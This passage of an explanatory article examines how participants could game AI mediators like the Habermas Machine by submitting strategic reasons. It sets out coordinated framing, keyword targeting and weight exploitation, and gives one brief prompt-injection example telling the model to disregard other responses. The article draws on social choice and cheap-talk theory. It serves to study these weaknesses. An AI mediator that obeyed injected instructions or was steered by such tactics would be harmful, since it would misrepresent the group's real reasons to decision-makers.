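# Gaming AI mediators that synthesize participants' stated reasons

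## How an AI mediator turns stated reasons into a group statement

An AI mediator is a language-model system that combines participants' written opinions into a group statement, a text meant to represent the group. These systems attract interest because older methods of consultation have limits. Chris Summerfield, one of the researchers behind the best-known AI mediator, told reporters that surveys give only limited insight into what people think, while citizens' assemblies are often costly, hard to organise and small (Taipei Times, 2024). A program would be appealing if it could turn hundreds of short essays into one page that most of their writers would accept.

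Participants write down what they want and why. The mediator has little else to work with, so participants have a motive to choose their words for effect. Someone who expects one reason to have more influence than another may write that one, whether or not she holds it.

The standard example of an AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described it in *Science* in 2024 in the paper *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding.

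### A session on compulsory voting

The supplementary materials to the *Science* article include records of whole sessions. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes one session from start to finish. In it, five people considered whether voting should be compulsory. Each participant first rated how much they agreed with the proposal, then wrote three to ten sentences giving their position and their reasons for it.

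The system drafted candidate statements from these opinions, and the participants ranked four of them. The winning statement acknowledged some possible benefits of compulsory voting but was mostly against it. It also included a proposal, which none of the five had made, that the government spend money on non-coercive ways of raising turnout. The model can build a new compromise from the reasons people give, so whoever chooses those reasons has some influence over which compromises are possible.

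Participants then wrote critiques of the winning statement, and the system used these, the original opinions and the first winner to produce revised candidates, which participants also ranked. In this session the revisions changed only minor details, and one participant stopped contributing partway through. The protocol ends with a choice between the initial and revised winners, followed by a survey in which people state their position again. In the end, four of the five agreed that the government should not fine people for failing to vote, while the participant who had stopped contributing still disagreed.

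Three components do the work between the written opinions and the statements that people see:

- The generative model is a language model that takes the question and all the opinions and writes many different candidate statements.
- The personalized reward model is a second, much smaller language model that predicts, from one person's written opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
- The simulated election counts those predicted rankings as if they were ballots and returns the winner.

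The explainer gives 16 as the number of candidate statements. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later paper by the designers (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), gives 32 as an example. The design doesn't require a particular number.

A full session thus contains two kinds of election. Predicted votes first decide which few statements participants see, and participants then cast real votes on those statements. A participant controls her real vote directly, while her predicted vote depends on what she wrote.

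The compulsory-voting session was unusual because the researchers used it to compare four ways of producing a statement, so only one of the four initial options came from the complete system. That option won the first vote. The winner of the second vote came from a version with the trained generative model but no simulated election. One session proves little, but across the whole study, Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn and found that the simulated election (the reward model together with the counting rule) contributed most to how highly groups endorsed the statements.

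### Scale and results

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, according to *Lessons learned*, a Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health series on research in science communication. Participants discussed subjects such as immigration, climate change and universal childcare. Each group had three to five people, according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), an account of a talk that Tessler and Bakker gave in Boston.

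To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed about 75 groups of six. The sixth person was presumably the mediator, since the system worked with at most five opinions. Participants preferred the machine's initial statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and of higher quality. But the human mediators had no training and, according to the *Habermas Machine* explainer, came from the same pool of recruits as everyone else. They increased agreement within the group about as much as the machine did.

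Agreement within groups rose by an average of eight percentage points over the full two-step process. The Taipei Times compares this to four people changing sides on a topic that splits a hundred people evenly. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions, without mediation, did not converge in this way. The team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to match the British population. When asked in Boston about polarized topics such as Brexit, Tessler said that the shifts in opinion were small but significant and that deeply entrenched issues remained largely unaffected.

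These measurements come from a real mediator with real participants, which is rare in this field. They cover whether people liked the statements and whether they moved closer together, but none compares the reason a participant wrote with the reason that participant held. No public decision depended on the sessions, so most people probably wrote what they thought, and the good results are best understood as results for sincere input. The headline figures do not show how the same system would perform with participants who had a stake in the outcome.

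### A single prompted model, and Polis

Many organisers would build something simpler. The simplest AI mediator is a single general-purpose chatbot, given all the contributions and told to write a summary that represents the group. This design has no competing candidate statements, no predictions about individual people and no count. Any weighing of opinions happens while the model generates the text, so organisers have no intermediate ranking to examine afterwards.

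The *Science* study offers some evidence that the extra parts were worth including. The team asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, to predict how participants would rank candidate statements. It did better than chance but significantly worse than the reward model, a far smaller system the team had trained on people's actual rankings. Language models have improved a great deal since, so the gap may have closed, but a single prompted model still has no step that gives each participant a vote.

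In Polis, an online consultation tool, participants submit short statements and vote on the statements of others. The software then groups people who vote similarly and identifies points of consensus and division. It can handle very large numbers of participants, but Tessler and colleagues argue that tools of this kind have a limited capacity to process what people write and may miss the reasoning behind a vote.

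That weakness partly protects against strategic reasons. A Polis user who votes against a proposal does not have to explain her vote, so she has no explanation to falsify. She can still vote insincerely or word a statement to attract votes, but other people judge that wording. With an AI mediator, a model processes the explanation, so the explanation's influence depends on how it affects the model.

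### What gaming means

Suppose Maria opposes compulsory voting because she thinks people with no interest in politics vote badly. She suspects that this reason would look snobbish and that no group statement would ever include it. So she gives an insincere reason for her sincere position, writing that fines for non-voters would fall hardest on the poor, a point she has never thought much about.

Maria has given a strategic reason, which is a reason stated for its expected effect on the outcome, not because the speaker holds it or gives it that weight. Someone who holds both views but considers the burden on the poor a minor point also gives a strategic reason if he presents that burden as what decides the matter for him. From here on, gaming means trying to steer a group statement by giving strategic reasons.

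Maria's misstated reason can do harm even though the mediator correctly records her as opposing compulsory voting, because the reason for an objection determines what would answer it. If the group statement opposes compulsory voting because of the burden on the poor, a legislator can exempt people on low incomes and claim to have met the group's concern. Maria would then get the policy she opposes, so the tactic can backfire. The legislator would also be misled about why people object. If several participants misstated their reasons as Maria did, the statement could attribute to the group a concern that hardly anyone in it has.

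False reasons are also harder to detect than false positions, which limits what researchers can establish on the subject. If a person claims to support a proposal and then ranks every supportive statement last, her rankings contradict her stated position. Maria's later rankings may fit her stated reason, because that reason and her real one favour the same side. An observer who has only her text and her votes usually cannot tell her from a sincere participant.

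### Coordinated framing, keyword targeting and weight exploitation

Gaming can take several forms, and a planned cycle lane on a shopping street will serve to illustrate them. The example is invented.

In coordinated framing, several participants agree to present their case in the same terms so that it looks widely and independently held. Suppose five shopkeepers oppose the cycle lane. One fears for his deliveries, another wants to keep her own parking space, and the rest have other complaints. They meet beforehand and agree to write about ambulances getting stuck in traffic. The mediator receives five texts raising the same concern, with no sign that the shopkeepers coordinated. They have misrepresented both their reasons and their independence, which matters because a concern that five people reach separately is better evidence of a problem than one they agreed to raise.

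In the Habermas Machine's protocol, participants never talk to one another and deal only with the mediator. Tessler and colleagues call this caucus mediation, and argue that it frees people from the pressure to give socially desirable answers and may make them more open about their true feelings. That may well be right, and it would reduce one motive for misstating reasons. Maria might have been franker if she was sure that nobody would connect the opinion with her. But the same privacy means that no neighbour who knows the shopkeepers can ask why they all give ambulances as a reason.

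In keyword targeting, a participant chooses words because he expects the model to treat text containing them as more relevant or important. A shopkeeper whose real concern is parking might describe the loss of three spaces as an "accessibility" issue affecting "vulnerable residents", believing that a language model will give those terms prominence in its summary. He can do this alone, but if he is wrong about how the model treats those terms, he has described his own opinion less accurately for no benefit.

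Weight exploitation means shaping a contribution to fit a mediator's known tendency to give some kinds of input more influence. For example, the Habermas Machine's designers reported that its statements after the critique round tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight. A shopkeeper who has read this and finds the first group statement tolerable could still write his critique as an aggrieved dissenter, hoping to pull the revision further his way. Whether this would work on the actual system is unknown, because the published finding describes minority views in general and may not extend to pretended ones.

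The forms overlap in practice. The shopkeepers could agree to cite ambulances because they believe a model gives priority to emergency services, which would be both coordinated framing and keyword targeting. Distinguishing the forms is still useful because one depends on a group that can organise itself, another on a model that is sensitive to particular words, and the third on public knowledge of how the mediator treats its input.

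### Honest persuasion, prompt injection and the operator

People often choose arguments to suit their audience, and most of this is harmless. A doctor who supports the cycle lane for both its health benefits and its effect on traffic may tell shopkeepers about the traffic. This is honest persuasion, because she holds that reason and doesn't exaggerate its weight in her thinking. It is harder to judge whether persuasion is honest when a speaker states a weakly held reason strongly, and any definition that includes weight will leave some cases in doubt.

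In an ordinary meeting, a reason works by convincing listeners who can question it and answer back. In a caucus-mediated session, other participants do not see Maria's text, and they see her reason only if it appears in a group statement. José Luis Martí, of Pompeu Fabra University, raised a related doubt at the Boston talk, asking whether the Habermas Machine brings people to agreement through argument or only collects and refines agreement that already exists. The GovLab reports that Tessler conceded the approach was "minimally deliberative". To the extent that Martí's doubt is justified, a reason in this setting is less an argument to fellow citizens than an input to a calculation, and participants face a weaker social penalty than usual for giving a bad or insincere one.

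Prompt injection is a different kind of attack, in which a participant submits instructions to the model instead of an opinion for the group, such as a line in a consultation response telling the model to disregard all other responses. Anyone who reads such a line can see its purpose, and the organiser can delete it without silencing anyone's view. A strategic reason is harder to remove safely because it looks like an ordinary opinion. Someone sincere could have written Maria's sentence about fines and the poor word for word, so an organiser who deleted it would risk deleting honest contributions too.

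Whoever runs the mediator can distort the result without writing an opinion, because the operator picks the question, the model, the number of candidates and the rule for counting. Tessler and colleagues note that an operator could adjust the counting rule to amplify minority voices. They present this as an advantage because people can inspect and debate a stated rule, but they can't do that if the operator keeps the rule secret. Bakker and Tessler acknowledged in Boston that it may be hard to detect that the system is overlooking certain voices when the ranking process is not fully transparent. This risk is serious, and possibly greater than gaming, but it calls for audits of the operator and has little to do with what participants write.

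The designers gave some thought to strategic participants. In an earlier system, the team had tried rules that add up how strongly each person is likely to favour a statement. Tessler and colleagues note that such rules may be more open to people who dramatically overstate their likes and dislikes. The Habermas Machine counts rankings instead, so this kind of exaggeration has no effect, because a ranking records only the order of a person's preferences. According to the *Habermas Machine* explainer, the researchers chose their counting rule, the Schulze method, partly for its robustness to strategic voting. Both precautions apply to how ballots are counted. Maria intervenes earlier, in the text from which the reward model predicts her ballot, and a sound counting method cannot detect whether the opinion behind a ballot was sincere.

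## What social choice theory and game theory predict about misreported reasons

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that no acceptable method of counting ranked ballots can rule out tactical voting. The designers of the Habermas Machine could therefore choose a counting rule that makes tactical voting difficult, but they could not ensure that it would never benefit a voter.

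A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) states the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers rules that accept every combination of rankings voters might submit, always return one winner, and allow at least three options to win. The only such rules that are strategy-proof are dictatorships, in which one particular voter's favourite wins whatever the others want. With only two options, majority voting is strategy-proof because nobody can gain by voting against the option they prefer.

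Suppose five people choose among three candidate statements by first-choice votes. Two favour X, two favour Y, and the fifth, Ana, likes Z best, then Y, then X. Ties go to X because the mediator drafted it first. If Ana votes for Z, X wins on the tie-break, which is her worst result. If she votes for Y, Y wins three votes to two, so she gains by hiding her first choice.

Ana misreports what she wants, while Maria misreports why she wants it, writing about fines and the poor when her real worry is uninterested voters. The theorem does not cover Maria's case because it takes only rankings as inputs, so two people with the same ranking count as identical whatever their reasons. A theory of misreported reasons has to start from a procedure that takes reasons as inputs.

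### How hard a profitable false ballot is to find

Even for ballots, the theorem guarantees only that a profitable lie exists in some situation. That situation may be rare, and the voter may not recognise it. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured how hard such lies are to find. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, in 26 sizes, each acting as one tactical voter in a group of 5 to 21, with three to six candidates and all other voters sincere. They judged each voting method by how much the networks gained by lying under it and how large a network had to be to gain anything.

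Each network received its own voter's preferences and one kind of partial information about the other voters, as a real voter might get from a poll. The six kinds included each candidate's number of first-place votes, a table of head-to-head winners, and who would win if everyone voted sincerely. The network then chose a ranking, from 720 possibilities when there were six candidates. The researchers scored each choice by how much it improved on a sincere ballot, and compared the networks with an ideal manipulator who knew every other ballot.

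Several of the eight methods compared rely on the idea of a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head.

| Method | How it picks a winner | What Holliday and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | Easy to manipulate, even with little information |
| Borda | Most points, with more points for higher places | The easiest to manipulate |
| Black's | The Condorcet winner, or the Borda winner if there is none | Shares much of Borda's weakness |
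| Instant Runoff | Repeatedly drops the candidate with fewest first places | Resists the networks, though the ideal manipulator does well |
| Nanson | Repeatedly drops candidates with below-average Borda scores | Open to manipulation in two of three simulated populations |
| Stable Voting | Breaks ties among Split Cycle winners by a further procedure | Barely manipulable with 11 voters, more so with 10 |
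| Minimax | The candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest | Among the two most resistant overall |
| Split Cycle | Discards the weakest result in every circle of defeats, then picks whoever remains unbeaten | Among the two most resistant overall |

The results also depended on how the researchers simulated opinion. When they placed voters and candidates on a plane and had each voter prefer the nearest candidate, even the best networks failed to gain against Minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle. In the other two simulated populations, sufficiently large networks learned to gain against all eight methods from the head-to-head table alone. First-place counts were much less useful. With six candidates, they helped against Plurality but hardly at all against the other methods.

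These results are fairly good news for anyone counting ballots in small groups. A participant in a caucus-mediated session writes her first opinion without seeing a poll of the group, so she starts with less information than most of these networks had. But the study tested only one manipulator at a time, so it doesn't cover coordinated groups like the shopkeepers who agreed to write about ambulances. It also didn't test the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses. Schulze always picks from the Split Cycle winners, but the results for Split Cycle may not carry over to it, because Stable Voting also picks from those winners and behaved differently with even numbers of voters.

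A failed search for profitable lies is also weak evidence that none exist. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes this problem in auctions whose rules are learned by a neural network. Designers test such an auction by having a program look for the most profitable false bid, but the program can miss it. A stronger search may then find profitable lies in an auction that looked truthful in training. The same caution presumably applies to the personalized reward model, which is also learned.

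### A traffic charge decided by its reasons

A committee of three must decide whether to charge drivers for entering the city centre. Its members agree that they should adopt the charge only if traffic harms health (p) and the charge would cut traffic (q). Member A accepts both claims. B accepts that traffic harms health but thinks drivers would pay and keep driving. C thinks the charge would cut traffic but doubts that traffic harms health.

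| Member | p: traffic harms health | q: the charge would cut traffic | Adopt the charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee could vote on the two reasons and let the decision follow from the results, which theorists call premise-based voting. Both reasons pass by two votes to one, so the committee adopts the charge even though two of its three members oppose it. If the committee instead votes directly on the charge, which is called conclusion-based voting, the charge fails by two votes to one.

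Under the direct vote, B has nothing to gain from lying, since he opposes the charge and his honest vote counts against it. Under premise-based voting, he can defeat the charge by falsely denying that traffic harms health, because p then fails by one vote to two. C could get the same result by denying q.

If B only wants to stop the charge, he can safely deny a premise without knowing what the others will say, because the denial can never help the charge pass. The neural networks had to work out from partial information which false ballot would help and when, whereas B can follow the same simple rule every time. A procedure that decides by reasons therefore removes one of the main practical obstacles to manipulation, which is the need for information about the other participants.

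Because of his lie, the minutes also record that the committee does not believe traffic harms health, when two of its three members believe it does.

### When every rule that handles reasons is open to manipulation

Dietrich and List work through a case of the same form, about a university tenure decision, and ask whether a better rule could avoid the problem. They study rules that take each person's yes-or-no judgments on a set of connected propositions and return the group's judgments. Such a rule is manipulable if a person who disagrees with the group on some proposition could make the group agree with them on it by submitting different judgments, perhaps about other propositions. B manipulates the rule in this way when he changes the decision on the charge by lying about health.

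They proved that a rule that accepts every consistent and complete set of individual judgments is immune to manipulation exactly when it is independent and monotonic. Independence means that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what individuals think of that proposition. Monotonicity means that extra support for a proposition never causes the group to reject it. Premise-based voting violates independence, because the group's judgment on the charge depends on what members say about health and traffic. A separate majority vote on every proposition satisfies both conditions, but it can lead the committee to accept both the health and traffic premises and still reject the charge, which contradicts the committee's own rule.

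Their impossibility result generalises this conflict. Suppose a rule always returns consistent judgments, leaves no question open, and could accept or reject any proposition that is open to doubt. Suppose also that logic links every proposition on the agenda to every other, directly or through a chain, as it does in the traffic case. Then someone can manipulate the rule unless it is a dictatorship. This is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem's counterpart for reasons.

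One solution is to let the group leave some questions open. The direct vote on the charge does this, since it leaves the questions about health and traffic undecided. A group can also require a large majority for every proposition. In the traffic case, nobody can consistently accept p, q, the rule that connects them and the rejection of the charge, so each member accepts at most three of the four. Five consistent members therefore give at most 15 acceptances. If the group accepts only what at least four of them support, accepting all four propositions would take at least 16, so the group can't contradict itself. No single member can gain by lying in the way B did, either. But if the group splits three to two on whether traffic harms health, it can't report a view on that question.

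Mediators may face a similar trade-off. Tessler and colleagues warn that a system optimised for endorsement in very large groups could write short, bland statements. A statement limited to what nearly everyone accepts would probably be harder to shift with one false reason, though nobody has tested this on a mediator.

Another way out exists if members can stand in a line so that, for each proposition, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. Majority voting on each proposition is then both consistent and safe. Some theorists of deliberation hope that discussion brings people closer to this kind of shared view of the issue. A, B and C cannot form such a line, because A alone supports the charge and would have to stand at one end, but B and C would both need to be next to him.

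### People who care about the outcome and people who care about the reasons

So far we have assumed that B cares only about the charge. Dietrich and List separate the opportunity to manipulate, which depends on the rule, from the incentive, which depends on what people want. An outcome-oriented person wants the group to reach her conclusion and doesn't care what reasons it gives, while a reason-oriented person wants the group to accept her view of the premises, whatever conclusion follows.

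If B is reason-oriented, lying leaves him worse off, because the committee then disagrees with him about both health and traffic instead of traffic alone. Dietrich and List proved that premise-based voting is strategy-proof for reason-oriented people in general, who might include judges concerned with precedent or scientists on an advisory panel. Supporters of deliberative democracy, the view that collective decisions should rest on public reasoning, often expect deliberation to bring out such motives, while economists tend to expect people to care about outcomes. Dietrich and List treat the question of which motives people actually have as an empirical one.

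If members care only about the outcome, B and C can each safely deny both premises, and A, who wants the charge, can safely affirm both. If all three do so, the charge fails by one vote to two, just as it would in a direct vote. Dietrich and List proved that, in general, the two procedures reach the same conclusion when everyone plays such a safe strategy. But voting on the premises also puts the committee on record as rejecting both the claim that traffic harms health and the claim that the charge would cut traffic, although a majority believes each of them. In this case manipulation restores the decision that most members wanted but falsifies every reason given for it. That is a serious failure for an AI mediator, whose product is largely a text about reasons, even if its recommendation is right.

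Someone can believe a proposition and still not want the group to accept it. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions warm the planet but would pay higher taxes if the group accepted this. Such a participant may misstate a premise even under a procedure that gives people who want the group to share their beliefs no reason to lie.

### How far an AI mediator decides by premises

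Like premise-based voting, an AI mediator takes in reasons, but it has no fixed list of premises and no agreed rule for deriving a conclusion from them. In the traffic case everyone can see that denying p blocks the charge, whereas someone writing to a mediator has to guess what effect a false reason will have. This makes lying riskier and the system harder to analyse, because the theorems apply to procedures whose steps a theorist can write down.

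A single prompted chatbot could easily behave like premise-based voting by accident. Given the opinions of A, B and C, it might note that most participants think traffic harms health and most think the charge would work, then conclude that the group supports the charge. Nothing in the design prevents this, and readers would find the finished statement well argued. B would then have the same incentive to deny the harm to health as under premise-based voting, but much less if the chatbot relies mainly on each person's overall position.

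The Habermas Machine is closer to a direct vote, since its simulated election counts predicted rankings of whole statements. The reward model predicts B's ranking from a text in which he opposes the charge, so if the model is accurate, it should rank statements in favour of the charge low for him, whatever he says about health. His stated reasons still help determine which candidate statements the generative model writes, and they can change how the reward model ranks statements that oppose the charge for different reasons.

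The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem gives grounds to expect opportunities for gaming, but it doesn't show how large they are. If the candidate statements were fixed and each participant could produce any predicted ranking she liked by choosing her words, her text would work as a ballot, and in some situations she would gain by writing something false. In the real system, however, the candidates change with the text, and nobody knows how precisely a participant can control her predicted ranking.

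The real vote that follows gives B some protection if the mediator misreads him, because he can rank a statement supporting the charge last. But he cannot vote for a statement that the mediator never wrote or never showed him.

### Talk that costs nothing

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that listeners cannot verify and that the speaker can send without effort or penalty. An opinion submitted to a mediator usually fits that description. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard analysis, modelling a well-informed sender and a receiver who hears the sender's message and then chooses an action that affects both.

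In a numerical version of the model, a resident knows how badly traffic affects her street on a scale from 0 to 1. The council knows only that every value is equally likely, and wants its response to match the true figure. The resident always wants a response 0.1 higher than that. If the council believed every number she gave, she would add 0.1. A council that understood this would subtract 0.1, so she would add more. She therefore cannot give an exact figure that the council should take literally.

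The resident can still be credible if she reports only roughly, saying "mild" when the true figure is below 0.3 and "serious" when it is above. The council responds with the average of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. At exactly 0.3, she would like a response of 0.4, which is midway between the two, so she has no reason to prefer either message. She prefers the lower response when the true figure is below 0.3 and the higher one when it is above, so she tells the truth in both cases. If she wanted a response at least 0.25 above the true figure, even this rough report would not be credible, and the council would learn nothing.

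Crawford and Sobel proved that, in a broad set of cases, the sender's equilibrium message in effect reveals only which range the truth lies in. They also showed that, under further assumptions, the receiver does better when the two parties' preferences are more similar. For a mediator, this suggests that people who broadly agree on what they want can tell one another a good deal, and that detailed reasons from people with strong and opposed interests deserve less trust.

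The prediction assumes a receiver who expects exaggeration and allows for it. In equilibrium the council is never fooled on average, but dishonesty leaves it with less detailed information. If a mediator instead took every text at face value, the resident would add 0.1 and get exactly the response she wanted, to the detriment of everyone who reported honestly. The Habermas Machine's reward model learned to predict how people rank statements, which doesn't obviously train it to account for their motives for writing what they did. If mediators correct for exaggeration less than the receivers in the theory do, cheap-talk models will underestimate how much participants gain by exaggerating.

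### How the voting rule affects honesty before a vote

In a committee, the people who talk also vote, and each speaker must consider how her words will affect the others' votes. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006) asked when everyone in a group would honestly share what they know before voting between two options.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen's main example is a jury of three. Each juror privately holds one piece of evidence, which points to the correct verdict with probability r. A cautious juror would convict only if all three pieces pointed to guilt, and a severe juror would convict if at least one did. The jurors announce their evidence before voting. Peter Coughlan had already shown that if the jurors' leanings differ and everyone knows them, no voting rule can guarantee complete honesty. Austen-Smith and Feddersen assumed instead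 that jurors do not know one another's leanings.

Suppose a severe juror on a three-person jury has evidence of innocence, and conviction requires a unanimous vote. What she tells the others about her evidence affects the verdict only if she then votes to convict, because her vote to acquit would block a conviction. She votes to convict only if another juror has reported evidence of guilt, and in that case lying about her own evidence can persuade a cautious juror who would otherwise have voted to acquit. If both other jurors report evidence of innocence, she can still vote to acquit after lying. She therefore lies, because doing so can help her and never hurts her.

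Majority rule takes away her veto, and the lie becomes risky. If both colleagues are cautious and hold evidence of guilt, lying secures the conviction that she would want. If both are severe and hold evidence of innocence, her lie persuades them to convict someone whom all the evidence favours, and she cannot stop them. Writing h for the probability that any other juror is cautious, Austen-Smith and Feddersen show that she does best to tell the truth when

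((1 − h) / h)² ≥ r(1 − r) / (r³ + (1 − r)³).

If the evidence is right 80 per cent of the time, the right-hand side is about 0.31, and the condition holds if h is at most about 0.64. By symmetry, a cautious juror with evidence of guilt tells the truth if h is at least about 0.36. When the two leanings are roughly equally common and nobody knows who has which, majority rule can support complete honesty.

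Under the general theorem's fairly mild assumptions, a unanimity rule supports full honesty only if everyone knows that all members would always agree once they had the same information. In that case, full honesty is possible under any voting rule, so requiring unanimity doesn't help. This is surprising because many people expect a unanimity requirement to encourage fuller discussion.

Honesty is even harder to sustain in other models. Meirowitz (2007), in *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation*, found that truthful communication is possible only if people with every kind of preference are optimistic that most of the group shares theirs. Odora, in *Deliberation and Voting*, analysed elections in which some questions have a correct answer and others divide voters by ideology, and concluded that truthful communication is never an equilibrium in a large enough electorate, whatever the voting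 rule. If this result carried over to mediators, deliberation among thousands of people would have a problem that experiments on groups of five could not reveal.

But these models assume that people can't verify each other's claims, and evidence can change the results. In *Deliberation with Evidence*, Mathis (2011) let committee members back their claims with proof and found the opposite pattern. Unanimity became the only rule that always produces full disclosure, and uncertainty about other people's preferences became a hindrance. A member who can prove what she knows can stay silent but can't lie convincingly, and her silence may make others suspicious. Many of the reasons people give a mediator are claims about their own values or experience, which they can't prove, but others can be checked, such as a claim that ambulances already get stuck on a particular street.

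The closest parallel to the unanimity case is a mediator whose organiser promises to publish a statement only if every participant accepts it. Each participant can then overstate her case in the opinion stage, knowing that she can still veto the result. The Habermas Machine gives nobody a veto. The parallel is loose because jurors hear one another's announcements, while participants in caucus mediation learn what others wrote only through the mediator's statement. No experiment has compared AI mediation with and without a participant veto, so the advice to avoid a veto rests on theory.

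### Whether insincere reasons can do some good

Some political theorists think these models are too pessimistic about public argument. Jon Elster, in "The Market and the Forum" (1986), examined the claim that public debate improves the people who take part in it. A speaker who opposes a proposed charge because it would cost him money cannot expect to persuade anyone by saying so, and has to argue from the common good. The hope is that someone who keeps arguing this way will come to care about the common good. Elster doubted how far this effect goes, but he later gave the idea its best-known name, "the civilizing force of hypocrisy."

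In Elster's later work, arguing before an audience can move a speaker's position towards one that other people can accept, even if he still wants what he wanted before. A speaker who adopts a principle for tactical reasons has to stick to it when it becomes inconvenient, or the audience will notice. He also has to avoid principles that match his own interests too neatly, because the audience will see through them. A motorist who argues against the charge on behalf of the poor may therefore have to accept a charge that exempts them.

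In "Laundering Preferences", published in the same 1986 volume, Robert Goodin argued that collective decisions may properly leave out some preferences, such as spiteful ones. He also suggested that people often filter their own preferences. The same person may want one thing as a driver and another as a citizen, and a public setting can bring out the citizen's view. On this account, Maria's statement about the poor might be less of a lie than it seems. If she does care about the poor and the setting brought out that concern, she gave a reason she holds, though perhaps she gave it more weight than she usually does.

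In "All Men Are Liars" (1998), Gerry Mackie disputed the broader claim that democratic talk is mostly insincere and therefore uninformative. He argued that pessimistic models leave out what makes political speech credible. People in politics deal with one another repeatedly, listeners can compare what different speakers tell them, and known liars lose influence. This is a good objection to any model with a single speaker, a single message and no future interactions. It also fits everyday experience, since people learn a great deal from colleagues whose interests differ from their own.

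These arguments apply less well to an AI mediator than to a parliament. Elster's argument requires an audience that remembers what a speaker said last time and compares it with what he says now, and Mackie's requires that a liar have a reputation to lose. In a caucus-mediated session, no participant can catch another in an inconsistency, and the group may never meet again. A mediator could in principle compare a person's opinion with her later critique, but the designs described so far ask it to combine views, not to hold people to them. Goodin's mechanism may apply better, since being asked to write for a group could bring out a person's public-spirited side even in private.

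A rule that participants must give reasons others can accept would not stop the lie in the traffic case. B's false claim that traffic does not harm health appeals to the common good and mentions nobody's private interests, so it would pass any test of public acceptability. Such a rule bars openly selfish reasons, and can encourage people who hold them to state more acceptable ones instead.

Even if the rule doesn't improve anyone's character, it could still encourage people to share information honestly. Austen-Smith and Feddersen find that, in their model, honest sharing depends on people not knowing one another's biases, and they take this as support for excluding arguments that reveal bias. Mathis's result points the other way when people can prove their claims, so the case for such a rule is strongest for unprovable reasons, which are most of what a mediator receives.

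Which of Dietrich and List's results applies depends on whether the duty changes what people want or only what they say. If writing for the group makes B care about getting the health question right, he becomes reason-oriented and no longer has a motive to lie, even under premise-based voting. If it changes only his wording, he will deny the harm to health in public-spirited terms, and an organiser will find his text as hard to tell from a sincere one as Maria's text is.

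## Where participants' text enters the Habermas Machine's calculation

A strategic reason could affect a Habermas Machine session when the machine drafts candidate statements, when it predicts rankings, when participants vote and when they write critiques. The published results are best read as applying to sincere input, so conclusions about strategic participants are inferences from the machine's design.

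### The pool of candidate statements

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues gave participants five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words, and the average was 65. The generative model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, wrote 16 candidate statements at a time. In the main experiments, the team repeated the drafting and the simulated election for each statement that participants saw, so a ballot of four statements required four simulated elections and 64 drafts.

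The best evidence that one person's text changes the statement comes from the machine's predecessor. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, collected opinions from groups of five but sometimes withheld one or two of them from the system without telling the group. All five people then rated their agreement with the resulting statement on a seven-point scale. People whose opinions the system received agreed more, by an average of 0.47 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), than people whose opinions were withheld. Both rated the statements' quality similarly, which suggests that the difference in agreement arose because the statements suited the included people better, not because they were badly written. Swapping one reason for another changes the input less than removing a whole opinion,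 so a strategic reason probably has a smaller effect.

Maria doesn't need her insincere point about fines and the poor to appear in most of the drafts. If each draft independently had a 5 per cent chance of featuring it, the chance that at least one did would be 56 per cent with 16 drafts and 96 per cent with 64.

A single unusual draft can win because of how the machine counts votes. Its designers wanted a rule that stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. The Schulze method does this for exact clones, which are candidates that every voter treats alike. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points out a drawback. If the model wrote 99 neutral statements that voters regarded as interchangeable, and one that insulted a minority, the insulting statement would win as long as a slight majority preferred it. By the same logic, one draft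 built around Maria's false reason could defeat 15 drafts without it.

In a group of five, her draft would still need a majority to beat a rival, so the reward model must predict that at least two other people also prefer it. A reason that appeals to nobody else is therefore useless to her. She has to choose her reason before any draft exists and without reading the other opinions. The reason's truth matters less, since the machine does not check facts and, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge, ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement.

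Several participants might work together to fill the pool with variants of the statement they want. Exact clones would gain them nothing, but Chooi and colleagues warn that drafts which differ even slightly in how voters rank them can have a large effect on the outcome. That effect is hard to predict, so it is probably more a weakness in the system than a useful tool for these participants. The pool has little protection against such variants. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues say that the original system had no special mechanism for making the candidates diverse or representative, and only stopped the model from proposing exactly the same statement more than once.

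### The ranking inferred from an opinion

The reward model, a smaller version of Chinchilla with 1.4 billion parameters, gives each candidate a score for how much one participant is likely to agree with it. The team trained it on people's actual rankings using a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers statement a to statement b depends only on the difference between the two scores:

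P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of a − score of b))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a difference of 1 gives about 73 per cent. The machine then ranks the candidates by score, uses that ranking as the participant's predicted ballot, and discards the size of the gaps between scores.

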